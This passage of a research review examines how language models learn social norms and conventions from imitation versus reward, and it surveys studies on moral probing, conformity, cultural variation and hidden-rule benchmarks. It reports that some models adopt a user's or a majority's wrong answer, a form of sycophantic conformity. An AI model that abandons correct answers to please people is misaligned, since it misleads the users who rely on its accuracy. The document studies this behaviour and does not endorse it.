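The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", and notes that each instance has so far needed its own fix or a costly return to the expert. Its examples include cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually did, and robots that link actions to a camera angle and ignore the instruction. (Some researchers reject the causal explanation. They blame the way a learner's own actions carry it into situations that the demonstrations never covered.)

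Language models face a similar feedback loop, since their earlier output becomes part of their input. If a model happens to leave out one header, its prompt then contains a file without a header, and it may continue as if the code belonged to a team that doesn't use them. The driving results don't prove that this happens with text, but they mean that low loss on human records is poor evidence that a model has linked a convention to the right community.

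### Two readings of an imitator

If a language model is an imitator, it matters how much of human behaviour imitation can account for. Two groups of researchers have given nearly opposite answers.

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries. They distinguish transmission, which is passing a belief or skill faithfully from one person to another whether or not it is accurate, from truth-seeking, which is building a picture of the world, acting on it, and revising it when new evidence contradicts it. They argue that a model trained to predict text does a great deal of transmission and little or no truth-seeking. Children do both. They may copy unnecessary details, but when they are trying to learn a skill, they also discard an adult's mistakes and failed attempts.

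Their experiments compared the two abilities. In one problem, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The pot would work, while the lid is only associated with coffee. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the object that would work 85% of the time, and the 30 adults did so 96% of the time. Five language models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the one that would do the job. Other experiments used a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models given the same evidence in words struggled, and some cited the researchers' own papers on the machine as the source of their answers.

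The models that failed were from 2023, and their failures don't show what current models can do. Success by a current model would not refute the argument either, because developers now train models on automatic checks as well as on text, and a check that rejects wrong answers is a form of contact with something outside the text.

A learner can discover the catch by experimenting with the box, but not the tap, which is an arbitrary convention. If language models are good at transmission and poor at discovery, such conventions should therefore be among the things they learn best, though Yiu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about norms.

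*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models people as something like language models. A person in this theory has no reward to maximise and acts by completing a pattern, in effect predicting what someone like them does in a situation like this. For example, Alice sees an apple and a banana and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save it, she probably eats the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but in every situation that involves apples.

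The theory defines conventions, sanctions and norms by how such an actor responds. Conventions are behaviours that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. To test whether an actor is sensitive to convention, one can replace some of its memories of one behaviour with memories of another. A sensitive actor becomes steadily more likely to switch as the replaced share grows. A sanction is information from other people that makes a behaviour less likely. A norm is a behaviour supported by a conventional pattern of sanctioning that holds among strangers. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier statement of the theory, treats sensitivity to sanctions as a separate property that actors need before norms can emerge among them.

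Sanctions in this theory work mainly by informing. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately does nothing to the prime minister, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. Pretraining could convey more than habits in the same way. Nobody punishes a model while it reads, but the text it learns from is full of people approving and disapproving of one another. The frequency matcher from the box example already passes the test for convention. An experimenter could separately check whether it would also tap more after reading that someone was told off for not tapping.

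The two groups disagree most sharply about truth-seeking. Yiu and colleagues think it requires a kind of learning other than imitation. Leibo and colleagues think that listing one's options, predicting their consequences and choosing the best is itself a norm, which communities such as economists and engineers teach and enforce. Leibo and colleagues point to a study of Hadza bow makers, whose bows provide most of their meat. The makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most explained their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". On this view, checking whether the tap does anything is also a practice learners can pick up from people who check things.

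The bow makers are good evidence that people can be highly skilled without understanding why their methods work. They are weaker evidence that nobody needs to understand, because someone had to find the better designs, even if by accident, and notice that they were better. Leibo and colleagues also begin with adults who already know their culture, and admit that their approach explains less about how children learn it. Much of the opposing evidence comes from childhood. They argue mainly that their theory is simpler, because pattern completion replaces both a drive to maximise and a list of what each person wants. But a large enough network can complete almost any pattern, so it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

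Still, both accounts imply that imitation is enough to pass on a convention. They differ over what reward training adds. If Yiu and colleagues are right, feedback from the world can teach a model things that no amount of text would. Leibo and colleagues think pattern completion can also explain how incentives affect people.

### When reward alone picks the wrong convention

Neither account rests on experiments that vary imitation and reward separately. Researchers have come closer to that with small networks, mostly in games where players have to coordinate. Conventions in these games differ from the tap because following them earns a reward once other players do the same.

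Two drivers who learn only from reward will settle on one side of the road, but it may be the side that everyone else in the country avoids. Both sides work equally well for the pair, so the outcome depends on their initial behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, addressed this by adding recorded behaviour to self-play, in which agents learn by playing with copies of themselves. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the recordings enlarge the existing convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play arrives at it.

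A small calculation shows how this can work. Let each of two identical drivers keep left with probability p, and give each a reward of 1 when they keep to the same side. If the partner's behaviour stays fixed, a driver gains from keeping left more often at a rate of 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Now add an imitation term, λ ln p, for recordings of local people who all keep left. The rate becomes

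$$2p - 1 + \frac{\lambda}{p}$$

With λ = 0.1, every pair that starts above about 0.36 ends up on the left. With λ above 1/8, every pair does, wherever it starts. The recordings only have to get the drivers to choose the local side. Reward then keeps them there, but it would not keep them doing the tap.

The board game Diplomacy is a much larger example. Seven players compete for control of 34 supply centres, and they have to cooperate to make progress. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, an agent that learned without any human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone but itself. Later work had more success by combining a search for strong moves with a KL penalty, which penalised the agent for departing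 from a model of human play. That agent predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much better. Imitation and reward can evidently work together when the task itself requires fitting in with people.

### Success without a shared vocabulary

Some tasks also let agents succeed without agreeing on anything. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, had populations of small networks invent words. A speaker sees a scene and sends one of 100 meaningless symbols, and a listener tries to pick out the object the speaker meant. Speakers learn from reward for successful games. Listeners learn to pick the right object, and in most versions they also have an imitation loss for predicting the speaker's symbol. The researchers measured conventionality as the probability that two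 random agents use the same symbol for the same object in the same scene.

They varied the weight on imitation in two kinds of population. In one, agents took turns speaking and listening, while in the other, each agent kept the same role throughout. The table shows results after two million games with ten agents and photographs of celebrities.

| Roles | Weight on imitation | Success | Conventionality |
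|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Alternating | 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Alternating | 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixed | 0 | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Fixed | 0.2 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| Fixed | 1 | 76.6% | 33.8% |

More imitation increased agreement but reduced success in both kinds of population. A fixed-role population trained for longer without imitation reached 95% success with only 16% conventionality. Each speaker had developed its own vocabulary, and the listeners had learned them all.

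The lack of imitation alone does not explain that result. Agents that alternated roles without an imitation loss still reached a conventionality of 54% to 76% across four sets of images, so taking turns mattered more than the explicit loss. These agents use the same internal representations for speaking and listening, so what they learn as listeners changes how they speak, and some copying happens even without an imitation loss. Success was also not always lower with imitation. On one of the four image sets, it was slightly higher with a moderate amount.

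The shared vocabularies were easier for newcomers to learn, a benefit that the reward in any single game didn't measure. When Toquebiau and colleagues added a newcomer to populations that had reached 95% success at naming colours, it needed about 10,000 games on average to understand a language that had developed without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 for one that had developed with imitation at full weight. A convention that doesn't improve the existing members' performance may still make a community easier to join. However, these agents invented their conventions rather than inheriting them from people.

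### Crossing the road

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did use human behaviour in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross a junction first. Players lose points for changing speed and many more for colliding. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and looked for what distinguished good games from bad ones. In the best games, the outcome became clear early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position usually went first.

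Each player was assigned an angle from 0° for selfish play to 90° for altruistic play. In good human games, the two angles add up to about 90°. An agent trained on task reward alone settled at a sum of about 75°, meaning the pair was too aggressive, and its mean collision probability stayed near 0.15. A second agent, with extra rewards for the patterns found in good human games, reached a sum of 90° and a collision probability of about 0.05.

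This is weaker evidence about norms than it seems. The task-reward agent started with weights from a model of human play, so its behavior did not come from reward alone. The second agent was penalized for departing from 90°, so it is unsurprising that it ended up there. The task-reward agent was also rewarded only for its own score, and in a tournament against other programs it scored fairly well, largely at its opponents' expense. Rewarding the joint score might have made it more cooperative. And the human pattern isn't clearly a norm, in the sense of a behavior that people's reactions sustain, because the players were anonymous and changed partners from game to game.

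Yang and colleagues trained four agents to imitate the human recordings, and none scored as well as an agent that had learned from a language model with the three patterns written into its prompt. The agent trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, perhaps because those games never showed anyone recovering from a bad start. Five language models also coordinated poorly when the prompt described only the task. Their training text presumably included a great deal about crossing the road, but text rarely records how two people adjust their speed from one half-second to the next, so the models had little of this to imitate.

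## Which norms does a model hold before any reward training?

A chatbot may have learned to avoid rude answers from web pages, from the demonstrations in instruction tuning, or from raters who marked rudeness down. To isolate what pretraining supplied, researchers have to test a base model. Few test base models on norms, partly because these models answer questions unreliably. Some compare a base model with the finished version its developer built from it, usually labelled "instruct" or "chat". Most developers use both instruction tuning and preference training to make the finished version, so a difference between the two models rarely shows whether imitation or reward was responsible.

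### Judging everyday behaviour

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four base models on everyday moral judgments, using 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers. For example, the model has to mark as true or false the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, did barely better than guessing. The 70-billion-weight version was right about 75% of the time. The chat versions of both scored roughly eight points higher.

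The base models did much better when the researchers searched for a consistent set of answers instead of asking for them one at a time. The search uses no human labels. It starts with random labels on a few claims, then adds and revises labels, favouring changes that remove contradictions and make each label easier for the base model to predict from the others. For every model, the resulting labels agreed with the crowd workers on at least 81% of Norm Bank items, which was better than the chat versions did when asked. On everyday cases from ETHICS, another collection of moral judgments, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 86% and Mistral-7B from 67% to 96%.

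Base models therefore seem to have learned more about everyday norms than their direct answers show, and part of a chat model's advantage is that it is better at answering questions. The percentages may overstate what base models have learned. Both collections were public before developers trained these models, so the training text may have included some of the items with their labels. The search also favours any distinction that makes the labels consistent, and for claims about conduct that distinction could be whether something sounds pleasant.

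We have to turn to finished models for a comparison with people. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans, on a scale from 0 to 9, of how appropriate various behaviors are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98% of participants.

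This comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who knows that most people disapprove of dancing on a bus, but personally doesn't mind it, counts as inaccurate. The models also made some odd mistakes, such as GPT-4.5 rating reading in church at 2.7 when people rated it at 6.4, perhaps because the people were thinking of hymn books. Strimling and colleagues credit the models' success to statistical learning from text, but these models had also been trained on human preferences, which could have taught them some of what they knew. We can't tell from either study how a base model compares with a person.

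### Moral categories inside base models

Researchers can also avoid the problem of asking a model questions by examining its internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 report by Schramowski and colleagues that language models organise moral judgments internally in ways consistent with people's sense of right and wrong. Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for finer distinctions using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. They tested seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, along with the instruct version of each.

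As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Yu and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of each of about 200 short scenarios per foundation, and did the same for scenarios about breaches of social convention. To find a direction for Authority, they took the average activation for Authority scenarios, subtracted the average for scenarios from other categories, and scaled the result to length one:

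$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B}{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}$$

A new text with activation h gets the score v · h, a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If texts about Authority tend to score higher than other texts, the category is at least partly linearly separable.

The new texts were Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The labels were not given to the models. In all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, posts about the foundation scored higher than a social-norm baseline, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The median gap was largest for Authority (0.39) and smallest for Loyalty (0.24).

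The result held in all 35 cases, but the gaps are modest. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.39 means that a random Authority post outscores a random baseline post about 61% of the time. A gap of 0.24 gives 57%, and guessing would give 50%. Yu and colleagues also report each gap at the layer where it was largest. Still, a direction that comes from short invented scenarios and carries over to real posts must reflect more than the scenarios' wording.

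They conclude that post-training "rewires but does not introduce moral structure". The claim that it does not introduce moral structure follows from the base results. The rewiring differed by model family. Instruct training widened the gap for Care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for Sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but narrowed it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. These comparisons use the layer where the base model did best, which puts the instruct model at a disadvantage, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases. Instruct training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, posts about a foundation scored below the baseline in 33% of layers in the base version, compared with 4% in the instruct version.

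Linear separability proves that a simple sum can extract information about a category from the activations, but that information may concern topics rather than morality. Posts about authority presumably mention police officers and bosses more often than posts about care do, so a direction that tracks such topics would separate them too. Separability doesn't prove that the model favours respect for authority, because predicting what a rebel will write also requires recognising the subject. The result is even less informative about conventions, which served as the baseline. It shows that text about morality differs from text about conventions, but not which conventions a base model has learned.

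Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model says by adding them to its activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral views. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, so the directions can influence answers in both base and instruct models. But this doesn't show that a model normally relies on the directions, which one would want to test by removing them.

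Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this with another set of 14 models, half of them base models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and measured how much more the model approved of the better one. Other pairs concerned etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. (An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens.)

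Removing the ten heads that they had picked out in each model using moral phrases took away a fifth to a quarter of the model's preference for the better phrase, whether the phrase was about morality or another norm. So these models use largely the same components to evaluate a theft and a rude remark, both before and after tuning. The components also matter when something good or bad merely happens to a person, so they are not specific to norms.

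The models could still tell the categories apart. After five examples, every model completed "is a matter of" with the category that human annotators had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases. But when Liga and colleagues removed the direction carrying the moral category from eight of the smaller models, the preference for the better moral phrase fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them. This doesn't contradict the result from Yu and colleagues, because they had found different directions. It shows that a model can represent a category clearly and name it, even though its verdicts hardly depend on that representation.

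### Going along with the majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone before them has given it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted this experiment for base and instruct versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They first collected factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own. Then they put each question in a dialogue where one to nine other participants all gave the same wrong answer before the model answered.

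All the models conformed to some extent, and the instruct version of Llama-3-8B conformed more as the majority grew. When the other participants gave assorted answers, adding more of them made little difference to that model. Instruct training reduced conformity in every family, by a large amount in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and a small amount in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models had not conformed much. In a related test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. The base version of Llama-3-8B went along with the user 63% of the time and the instruct version 25%, so this model already tended to agree after pretraining.

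The base models' conformity may be a response to repetition rather than a social tendency. In a text that has just repeated "I choose B" six times, a seventh is statistically likely, whoever the speakers are. Zhu and colleagues found that their models gave a great deal of attention to the repeated answer. When they replaced the list of answers with one sentence saying that all the previous participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially, even though the majority was the same. Conformity also fell when one participant gave a different wrong answer, much as it did with one dissenter in the children's experiments. Repetition can't easily explain why majorities were more persuasive when their tone was confident. But the comparison between base and instruct models used bare answers, without any tone, so repetition remains a likely explanation for the base models.

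Psychologists distinguish conforming because others may know better from conforming to be accepted. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separates these motives with a question that has no right answer, whether a group should display an apple or a banana. The researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that colleagues preferred the other. They then changed one sentence of the prompt at a time, varying whether the ballot was secret or named, whether the vote counted towards a performance review, and whether the colleagues were permanent or temporary. In a separate comparison, they varied whether the colleagues had seen the room.

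Four of six models switched to the colleagues' fruit more often under a named ballot than under a secret one. A fifth, GPT-5.1, barely reacted to the named ballot but switched much more often when the vote would count in a performance review. The same five also conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, never conformed. The colleagues' statements were identical under secret and named ballots, so repetition can't explain the difference between the two ballots.

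These models act as though approval matters, perhaps because of what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated stake, inherited from training. But all six had already been through preference training, which directly rewards approval, so the experiment would need to test base versions to show that pretraining was the source. It also used only one question, about fruit, and a model may recognise a named ballot followed by a performance review as the start of a familiar story about office politics.

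### Whose norms?

A model trained on web text learns the norms of the people who wrote it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched answers to moral questions from OLMo 2, a model with public training data, to documents in that data. For answers in English, more than 90% of the matches came from one large web crawl. But that crawl supplies most of OLMo 2's pretraining text anyway, and the model may not have learned its answer from the matching document.

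Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four finished models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models had to estimate how appropriate each society would find 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. Their estimates varied between societies by less than half as much as the real ratings. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. (An earlier study by Ramezani and Xu in 2023 asked whether English-language models capture how countries differ over contested moral issues such as divorce and homosexuality.)

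The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when they find the behaviour vulgar. If so, models learn mainly about the differences in norms that people discuss, and miss those that everyone takes for granted.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The average of all 90 societies was further away, so the models' default ratings are much nearer to those of one community than to an even mixture of the world. But that community is the models' idea of America. When the researchers used real survey ratings instead, the United States was only between the 4th and 24th closest society.

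Some of this flattening may come after pretraining. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at each stage of the training that turned it into Tulu 3. The model read short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions about values. The table shows how widely its predictions varied compared with people's answers, where 1 means they varied equally. "Western" here means Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

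| Stage | Correct | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After task-reward training | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Almost all the loss in the variety of human opinion happened during instruction tuning, which is imitation, and it was worst for the countries outside the Western group. The two reward stages changed little. A model can evidently lose this variety before any reward is involved, if developers train it on a narrow enough set of demonstrations.

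The base model's wide spread may not reflect better cultural knowledge. Always picking the most common answer to each question would give the right answer 52.6% of the time, more often than the model did at any of these stages. Some of the spread could be noise, which would affect all countries alike. But the base model's answers were closer to the overall distribution of people's answers than those of any other model Ziaei tested, which is unlikely to result from noise alone. It is hard to say more from six questions and one base model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) found that later fine-tuning towards one side of a cultural disagreement can weaken even a model's ability to recognise the other side.

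A model's knowledge of a local norm does not determine how much weight it gives that norm. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on scenarios in which someone's preference conflicts with a local custom. In one, a diner in India wants to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The models chose whether the person should follow the custom. The instruct version of Llama sided with the preference more often than its base version did, and Qwen showed a slight shift in the same direction. The instruct versions of DeepSeek and Mistral sided with the custom more often than their base versions did, and Mistral's shift was the larger of the two.

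Llama and Mistral both became more responsive to the moral directions after tuning in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but they changed in opposite ways in Borah and colleagues' study. The exact model versions differ between the studies, but this contrast is another reason not to infer a model's choices from its internal categories. Borah and colleagues also ran the scenarios with people in five countries, who agreed least when judging their own culture. Models often matched the majority's choice but predicted poorly how divided people were, with a correlation of at most 0.24. A model that had learned to imitate the community's full range of behaviour should have done better, but this comparison with people also covers finished models.

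### How far this evidence goes

There is fairly good evidence that base models have **knowledge** of norms. They can label everyday conduct as acceptable or not, once researchers find a suitable way to elicit the labels, and they can classify a lapse as one of morals or of manners. The separable directions are weaker evidence than either ability, because a model could have them without being able to state any rule.

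There is little evidence that models follow norms before reward training. Conformity is a behavior, but the model conforms by matching other answers in the prompt, which may involve no norm from pretraining. In the scenarios about customs, the model only recommends what a fictional person should do. None of these experiments measures how often a base model follows a norm that the prompt doesn't mention.

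These experiments provide no evidence about **enforcing**, because nobody in them breaks a rule to see how the model reacts. The code-review test would work even on a base model if the experimenter measured the probability the model assigns to the reviewer complaining about the missing header.

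## Do models copy useless steps, and can they tell a rule from a habit?

In 2023, Yiu and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to see whether large models copy as selectively as children do. Later experiments bear on this question, including three from 2026 in which a model joins a group with a hidden rule and has to work it out from how the others behave and react.

These experiments test what models pick up from their prompts, not the norms stored in their weights. The models had also been through post-training, so the results can't show which stage of training made them good or bad at learning rules.

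### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues had three agents debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two agents ran on GPT-5 nano and were given a rule, such as including a star symbol in every message or beginning with the invented word "gramblix". The third agent, the newcomer, ran on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B and wasn't told the rule. Each debate had three rounds of discussion after the initial answers. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, the other two shared their reasoning with it; otherwise, they refused to engage. Access to their reasoning made the newcomer noticeably more accurate, so following the rule had a practical benefit.

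The researchers wrote 48 rules, a few of them as demanding as replacing every "and" with "drendal". The newcomer worked through 50 questions under each rule, mostly watching at first and then taking part more and more often.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only its memory, a record in its prompt of up to ten recent debates. It failed to learn the rules, even though following them would have improved its answers. But the model was small, and its prompt did not mention that a rule might exist, and only told it to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if the others would not engage.

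Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate language model that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in past transcripts.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the rule seems to be, then edits the message to fit.
- Contrastive compares messages from agents who know the rule with messages of the newcomer's that they refused to answer.
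- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents takes the rule to be, and whether that agent is teaching or enforcing it.

The modules helped, but their success depended heavily on which language model they used. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer followed the rule 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. The simplest design, Direct Edit, did best overall, with 61%. In an exploratory test on six rules with Qwen3 8B, adding steps to estimate what the others thought of the newcomer raised the Theory of Mind module's score only from 20.0% to 21.1%.

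These scores depend on two abilities, finding a rule and carrying it out. The newcomer followed the rule 61% of the time when it required adding a symbol or fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time when it required using a word an exact number of times. A model that knew such a counting rule could still miscount. Other gaps have no obvious social explanation. Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B followed the rule 62% of the time when it had to open with "gramblix", but less than 2% of the time when the required word was "zorbax".

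### Habits copied along with the rule

To test for overimitation, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The other agents also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", but a newcomer could leave all three out and still get an answer. The researchers measured the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any of the habits.

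Modules that followed the rule better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The two designs most focused on sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, still copied the habits, though somewhat less.

Some of the copying can be traced to the rules that the modules wrote down. In the lightning-bolt debate, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must include the bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", and it invented separate uses for them, such as marking paragraphs with the bolt. In another debate, where the rule was to include a star, the Contrastive module left the star out of its written rule and described "velmish" as compulsory. More accurate descriptions did not come with less copying, and a description could include the true rule but still list the habits alongside it.

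The comparison between habits and rules is slightly unfair, though. A newcomer has one chance to follow the rule but several chances to copy a habit. Suppose it reproduces each of four features half the time, independently, and only one of them is the rule. It then follows the rule in 50% of its messages but copies at least one of the three habits in

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 87.5\%$$

of them, without treating the habits any differently from the rule. "Side" is also an ordinary English word that could turn up by chance. So copying habits more often than the rule does not mean that a module prefers habits. It is still a failure to tell them apart.

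Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models are good mimics but can't tell which behaviours a community enforces. Another possible explanation is the instructions they gave the modules. They told Direct Edit to make the message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", so a module that reproduced a habit was following its instructions. They told the Contrastive module to find the smallest rule that explains the differences between the other agents' messages and the newcomer's. That is a better instruction, but habits also produce such differences. The Theory of Mind module had to find what was present in every message from the agents who knew the rule, which should exclude one agent's quirk. However, the researchers pooled those agents' messages without labelling the speakers, which made a quirk harder to trace to one agent.

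Copying everything may also be sensible. Suppose that copying a feature costs c, that being shut out of the debate costs G, and that the newcomer puts the probability that the feature is required at π. Copying is worthwhile whenever

$$\pi G > c$$

and a star costs almost nothing. A newcomer that copies every feature gets its answers and never has to find out which one mattered. To learn that, it would have to leave one out and see what happened.

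The researchers therefore raised c by introducing habits that use up a lot of words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, or presenting the answer as a historical timeline, and by telling the newcomer and its modules that responses could not exceed 200 words. A newcomer that could tell rules from habits would drop the sonnet and keep the lightning bolt. Instead, accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best rule-follower, both fell by more than 50%. The preschoolers in Keupp's experiment, by contrast, became more selective when copying used up materials.

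Scores fell most for the modules and models that had copied most in the earlier test, which suggests that they kept copying. But a word cap can lower both scores by itself. A response that uses its 200 words on a sonnet has no room for an answer or a rule, so even a module that copies only occasionally would lose points. The long habits also make a lightning bolt easier to miss in the transcripts, so the modules may have become worse at finding the rule. The newcomer's ordinary prompt already asked for fewer than 200 words, so the main change may have been the habits rather than the limit. Testing short and long habits under the same enforced limit, and counting the copied habits directly, would separate these effects.

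Still, the free-copying test is good evidence that these modules don't separate rules from habits on their own. It is weaker evidence that language models in general can't separate them, because the largest model known to have inferred the rules, Gemma 4 31B, is mid-sized.

### A café with an unwritten rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models in a different setting. A newcomer enters a café drawn on a grid and has to reach a place such as the counter or a chair, then leave by a door. Other agents, all simple scripted programs, do the same while obeying one hidden rule. There are 50 rules, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, forming a queue that bends to the left, or sitting in an area reserved for one's colour. A red cross, visible to all, appears on any agent that breaks the rule.

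The newcomer gains 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so a shortcut that breaks the rule is never worth taking. It has 200 steps to learn. One of the other agents doesn't know the rule either, so the newcomer can watch someone else break it. When a language model plays the newcomer, it writes down its current hypothesis after each step, and its last hypothesis carries over unchanged into the tests. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that the shortest route breaks the rule. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation.

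| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new places | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rule in its prompt | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person on each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

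Ministral-3-8B was the best of four small open models. The human figure covers only 25 of the rules. Fifty participants tried two rules each, so about four people attempted each rule, and the table uses the best result among them. This figure was meant to show that people can solve the tasks, and it does, but it doesn't show that an average person would beat Claude Opus 5.

Unlike the debate scores, the fifth row separates working out a rule from following it. GPT-5.6 Sol followed most rules once it had them in writing, so its main difficulty was working them out. The models also differed in which rules they worked out. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of tests with queueing rules but 30% of those about sharing space between groups, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21% and 48%, respectively.

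The stronger models' hypotheses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the newcomers continued to break the rules. Li and colleagues found that the hypotheses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after it had watched others comply. Human participants mostly reported relying on watching others, either alone or in combination with their own violations.

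In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol settled at step 40 on the hypothesis that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept its hypothesis until step 96, when the newcomer was penalised for a move of its own.

The newcomer's limited memory made this apparent failure to learn from others more likely. Its prompt contained only the ten most recent steps, with an average of about three such moves per step, so it could see roughly 30 of the 173 at a time. The record listed where the other agents had been, but not whether they had received a red cross. Their crosses appeared only in the current image, so the newcomer lost them unless it had mentioned them in its own reasoning. The record did mark the newcomer's own violations, and up to five older ones stayed in the prompt after the steps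 around them had been dropped. Some of the advantage of first-hand evidence may therefore come from this difference in the record. A fairer test would store everyone's violations in the same way.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) found a different result in group chats. It tested six models in 1,000 simulated chats each, with three or four other participants who followed a hidden norm. In one group, for example, participants respond to bad exam results with dark jokes and treat sympathy as out of place. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm in a smaller share of their later actions when the other participants had followed it more often before the model's first violation (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open-weight models showed no such relationship.

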